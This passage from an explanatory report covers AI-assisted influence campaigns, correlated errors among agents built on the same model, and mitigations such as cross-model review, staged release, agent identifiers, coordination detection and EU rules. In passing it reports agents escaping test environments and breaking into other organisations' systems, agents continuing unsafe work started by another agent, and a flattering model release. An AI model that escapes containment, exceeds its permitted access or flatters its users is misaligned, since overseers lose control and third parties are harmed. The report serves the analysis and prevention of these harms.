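| The goal, identities and regular group planning | 1.19 | 0.33 | 4.56 |

A cascade here means a post and all the re-shares and replies that follow from it. Coordination made posts travel further, but comments did not increase and the audience became no more diverse. The agents' posts also became slightly more alike. Each row comes from three runs, and the audience consisted of language models, which may respond to visible popularity differently from people. Re-sharing a hashtag also does not mean that someone will change their vote.

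### Campaigns that AI companies have found

The Africa review, from October 2026, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running political campaigns at scale. It places campaigns on a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Many accounts keep separate personas, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
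4. Agents also revise their intermediate goals and keep a campaign going by themselves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one of the more automated cases, in which a commercial service used Claude to orchestrate more than a hundred social media accounts that promoted its clients' political messages. The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that a state was involved. The case is well short of the fourth level because a business was choosing the clients and the messages.

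People play a larger part in most of OpenAI's cases. The company reported banning two clusters of accounts that probably came from China (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and used ChatGPT to write posts and automate some of their routine work. They also used it to polish their work reports, which suggests an office with managers. In August, the company announced that it had banned accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described expert institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

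One provider's refusal may not stop a campaign. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an effort to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much wider set of operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that campaigners may use several companies' models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and accounts.

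One campaign spread false claims about leaked ChatGPT user data, but most of the posts that OpenAI found received little or no response. The company put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). Where posts did attract attention, the use of AI did not seem decisive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason.

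Anthropic has also tested whether a model could run such a campaign with little help. Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier models but still needed substantial human direction, and it could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own (*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary). The fully trained version refused the task from the start. Stronger models have come out since, so the finding about ability may be out of date.

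These reports are a biased sample. A provider sees only the campaigns that use its own models, and it can't monitor a campaigner who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. The campaigns that hide best are also the least likely to appear in a report. Known campaigns still rely on people, but a more autonomous one could exist undetected.

The Africa review still gives reasons to expect campaigns that combine people and AI first. Models perform less well in many African languages than in English, and fluent text can still miss the political and cultural context. Local people can supply that knowledge, along with established accounts and a reputation, while AI supplies volume and translation. In one state-backed campaign cited in the review, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The models' weakness in these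 languages offers only partial protection, because moderators' tools are also weak in them.

### Attention or apparent agreement?

The main objection to the *Science* article is that campaigns lack people's attention and trust, and have never been short of text. If a post moves its readers by 5 points but only 2% of voters read it, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. Ten times as many posts won't change that average if the same 2% read them. The Russian campaign of 2016, the hidden assistant and OpenAI's low-engagement cases all fit this objection. Even Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who found AI so persuasive, suggest that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness in practice, because exposure varies far more.

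Defenders of the swarm argument can reply that most of this evidence concerns single messages or a single AI. A reader who ignores one stranger's opinion may still notice when everyone seems to share it. A campaign may also need to reach only a few influential readers. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, which limits a campaign's direct reach. But according to the Africa review, those online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who could mistake a manufactured consensus for public opinion and pass it on by radio or word of mouth.

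The reply is weakened by the fact that apparent agreement also depends on attention, because people have to notice more than one persona to see them agree. Suppose that 100 personas each reach a random 1% of a population. About 63% of people will see at least one persona, and 26% will see two or more. If each persona reaches only 0.1%, about 10% of people will see at least one, but fewer than 0.5% will see two or more. A tenfold drop in each persona's reach therefore shrinks the audience that could see agreement more than fiftyfold. This makes synthetic consensus more plausible in a small community, where people repeatedly encounter the same accounts, than across a whole country. Visible like counts could partly overcome this limit, since a single number can suggest thousands of supporters.

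The existing experiments can't settle the dispute. Velez and colleagues let people decide what to talk about but used only one AI voice, while Song and colleagues varied the number of voices but had every participant's attention. A better test would give consenting participants a realistic social media feed for several weeks. Some would see the same arguments from one account and others from ten apparently unrelated accounts, and the researchers would separately vary how often the arguments appeared. If only attention matters, opinions should depend only on how often people saw the arguments. If apparent agreement has its own effect, ten accounts should change opinions more than one does at the same level of exposure, and should also change what people think the majority believes.

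Platforms already hold some of the other evidence. When they remove a coordinated network, they can use their records to count how many of its personas each user saw. If almost nobody saw more than one, synthetic consensus had little chance to work in that campaign. If many users saw several, researchers could compare those users' later posts with the posts of similar users who saw the same claims from a single account.

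## Measures to limit the spread, and how well each is supported

A safeguard against one route of influence can be useless against another. If a thousand agents recommend the same supplier because they run on the same model, stopping them from reading each other's messages won't change their recommendations. Running half of them on another company's model might, but it wouldn't help if a campaigner had told all the agents what to write. Researchers have tested short warnings and separate reviewers in experiments on rule-breaking. The evidence for most other measures is less direct.

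### A second model to check the first

A company can have one model do the work and a different one check it, which guards against the errors that copies of one model share. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, points out that when the copies all make the same mistake, a human operator sees only several agents in agreement. The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on unusual or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

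Choosing a reviewer from a different brand is not enough, because rival products may well call the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Models from different companies may also have learned from overlapping data, and their measured errors overlap considerably. A deployer therefore needs to know which model each product uses and count how many of the first model's known mistakes the second one misses.

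The obvious objection is that variety may mean using a worse model. Suppose an agent approves or rejects 1,000 payments and gets 50 wrong. A second copy of the same model would also get 50 wrong, including 40 of the same ones. A weaker model from another company would get 100 wrong, but only 20 of the same ones. In this invented example, the two reviewers would perform as follows:

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct decisions questioned |
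|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Weaker, different model | 30 | 20 | 80 |

The weaker model catches 20 more mistakes but raises 70 more false alarms. It is the better reviewer if a missed mistake does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The company can still use its best model for the work itself.

The objection has more force if a regulator makes firms use different models for the same job, such as ranking applicants. Monoculture theory partly answers it, because Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can all lose by adopting the same tool, even when it is more accurate than what each had before. But in the small hiring example earlier, the firms lost only when the shared tool was slightly better than their staff. When it is much better, the theory implies that employers gain by sharing it, although every firm that uses it will still turn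 away the applicants it wrongly rejects.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers did best when they used the newest model from each company. This suggests choosing among good models instead of forcing anyone to use a poor one. Gradient Institute also recommends using different methods of checking, such as human review and fixed rules. A rule that blocks any payment above the contract price doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, but it catches only overpayments. Every extra model or method adds work, and the institute warns that variety may reduce consistency and efficiency.

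### Fixed versions and staged release

When deployers on fixed versions switch to an update on different dates, a change in the model's behavior reaches users gradually, unless a retirement date forces everyone to switch at once. The drawbacks are that these deployers get the provider's improvements later and the provider has to keep old versions running.

In a staged release, the provider sends a small share of requests to the new version, compares the results with the old version's, and increases the share if nothing looks wrong. The old version supplies a baseline, which providers otherwise lack when they look for a slight bias. Suppose a model makes a million supplier recommendations a day, and an update would raise one supplier's share from 50% to 51%. If 1% of requests go to the new version, it makes 10,000 recommendations a day. Chance typically moves the share in a sample that size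 by half a percentage point, so one day's result would be ambiguous. After four days, chance typically moves it by only a quarter of a point, and the one-point shift is clear. By then the update has changed about 400 recommendations, compared with 40,000 if every request had gone to the new version.

Staged release works only for traits that the provider measures. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. A small trial can also miss effects that depend on how many agents have the new version. If only 1% of the agents in a group have it, the other 99% may keep them following the existing conventions, and a new convention may emerge only after most agents have switched. The evidence for staged release comes from arithmetic and from incidents like OpenAI's, not from trials that compare it with releasing to everyone at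 once.

### Testing agents in groups

Developers usually test one agent at a time. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano, Gradient Institute's chief scientist, on why that is not enough: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The institute's report for the department recommends controlled simulations first, then monitored pilots.

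Experiments strongly support the claim that single-agent tests can miss behaviour that appears when agents interact. In the naming game, some groups consistently settled on a letter that their agents had not favoured when alone. In Wu and colleagues' workplace scenarios, agents that behaved well on normal tasks often continued unsafe work that another agent had started.

A group test is a less certain guide to behaviour in deployment, because changing which agents could contact each other sometimes changed the convention they reached. Ten models can fill five roles in 100,000 ways, without counting differences in who can contact whom, so a developer can realistically test only the arrangement it plans to use. It would need to repeat the test after a model update.

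When agents from different companies interact, nobody can assemble the whole group in advance to test it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers cases where an organisation may govern only one of the agents involved. A shop could test its sales agent against simulated buyers, but it won't know what instructions real buyers have given their agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios for smart electricity grids and social welfare. These can help testers decide what to simulate, but they don't show how likely a failure is.

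### Identifiers that show which agent acted

An identifier helps others respond to what an agent does, but it doesn't restrict the agent. An investigator could trace a harmful instruction back through a chain of agents, and a website could block one faulty product without blocking the others.

The simplest identifier is a line of text that a program sends to a website to identify itself, but any other program can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30 agents they studied, signed its requests this way at the end of 2025. Seven agents had published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, while six appeared to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

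A signature of this kind identifies the product that sent a request, but not the user it was sent for. Naming the user to every website would reveal a lot about that person's life. A provider could instead keep the link between agent and user private and disclose it only in an investigation. A signature also doesn't show that an agent is safe. LiteLLM's own system, for example, signed a malicious release.

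Developers also have reasons not to identify their agents, since websites may block agents that are identified. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. A campaigner who runs an open-weight model has even less reason to identify their agents. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing accidents among agents whose developers want them to be traceable. There is little evidence yet that identifiers reduce spread, but their absence on Moltbook shows how hard it is to find a cause without them.

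### Accounts that agree too often

Platforms can look for campaigns by checking whether accounts post in the same places more often than they would by chance. Suppose a forum has 400 threads, and two accounts each comment on 20. If each chooses threads independently and at random, they will share one thread on average (20 × 20/400). Sharing twelve would be very hard to explain by chance, especially if the comments arrived seconds apart, as those from four prolific Moltbook accounts did.

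But unrelated people don't choose independently. Two supporters of the same football club will comment on the same matches. The number of comparisons is another problem, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. A test that wrongly flags one pair in a million would still flag about 50 innocent pairs.

Language models make wording a less reliable clue to common control, because a campaigner can have every persona write differently and strangers who polish their posts with the same model may sound alike. Improbable agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but investigators also need other evidence of common control, such as shared logins or payments. Model providers may hold some of that evidence. Anthropic, for example, found a commercial service using Claude to run more than a hundred political accounts. Such cases show that detection can succeed, but not how many campaigns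 it misses or how often it implicates people who organise openly.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a model's reach a legal consideration for regulators. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and go into many products, and it imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's provider to the products built on it. The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights.

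The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models, using a list of criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. Besides the model's size, training and input types, they include:

- the number of registered business users, with a presumption of high market impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 of them in the EU
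- the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold
- the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about the model's market impact, which is one of several things the Commission weighs.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that reach creates risks of its own. A political or cultural bias may have a trivial effect on one conversation but a considerable effect across millions, even if the model is far from the most capable. They consider these risks less severe than those of dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already present. The study was written for the Commission's research centre and does not represent its official view.

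A model's reach is hard to count because its provider sees a furniture shop as one API user, however many customers use the shop's chat window. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering access to a model, through an API or a chat window, report their number of users every month so that a regulator can add up the totals. They count only people who use the model directly, because indirect exposure would include practically everyone online. This method leaves out a job applicant whom the model rejects and counts a person who runs a hundred agents only once.

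It is also unclear how much reach matters on its own. According to a recital in the Act, either high-impact capabilities or reach can create systemic risk. But the experts who led work on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, consider frontier capabilities the core of the definition. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. On their reading, the provider of a cheap, mediocre model could have no such duties even if thousands of businesses used it.

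The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions with the provider. A recall would stop a fault at its source, but it could also cut off every product that depends on the model, as the withdrawal of Fable did.

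### Do the rules cover interaction between agents?

The EU AI Act's rules address the spread of a model's influence through agents only indirectly. The European Commission says the Act's existing rules for models and AI systems also apply to agents, and that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". These criteria concern what one model can do, but shared conventions or ways of cheating may emerge only when several agents interact.

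*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, regulators have two things to supervise, the model and the finished system, each with its own provider. The law does not treat a group of agents from several companies as another thing to supervise. The paper also notes that, as of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles. Those assumptions fit poorly when an agent picks up a habit from another company's agent.

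Under the Code of Practice, providers should consider the other software that a model may foreseeably be built into. A provider could read this as including other agents, which would bring in some interactions between agents, but this chapter of the Code applies only to models, not to the systems built from them.

An early test may come from the summer of 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers these incidents. OpenAI's agents had influenced each other, but the possible violation is a company's failure to assess its own risks. A case could therefore succeed without settling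 who is responsible when agents from different companies interact.

### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial rules address dependence on a supplier more directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. EU supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, and then inspect it, if it is hard to replace and its failure would be widely disruptive. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that rents Claude through Amazon is therefore using a supervised supplier, even though Anthropic, which develops Claude, was not on the list.

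Britain's rules for critical third parties also took effect in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must report major incidents to regulators and test how they would cope with serious disruption. A model provider could qualify under either regime if enough financial firms came to depend on it.

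Both sets of rules mainly concern outages, cyberattacks and similar disruptions, and neither limits how many banks may use one model. A model that runs reliably could pass a resilience test even if it underestimated the same risk at forty banks and led them all to make the same kind of bad loan.

### What companies disclose

Most of these measures depend on knowing which products use which models. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends that providers share information about downstream applications. Its follow-up, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, assessed 13 providers using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the leading providers had made significant progress in sharing information about usage, but the rest often lagged. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect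 jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are.

Agent developers disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the record, but only four developers responded with substantive comments.

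Partnership on AI notes that companies increasingly report to governments in private under voluntary commitments and recent laws. Private reports may be enough for a regulator considering a recall, but a company choosing a second model to check the first, or a researcher studying why many agents agree, would need the information to be public.
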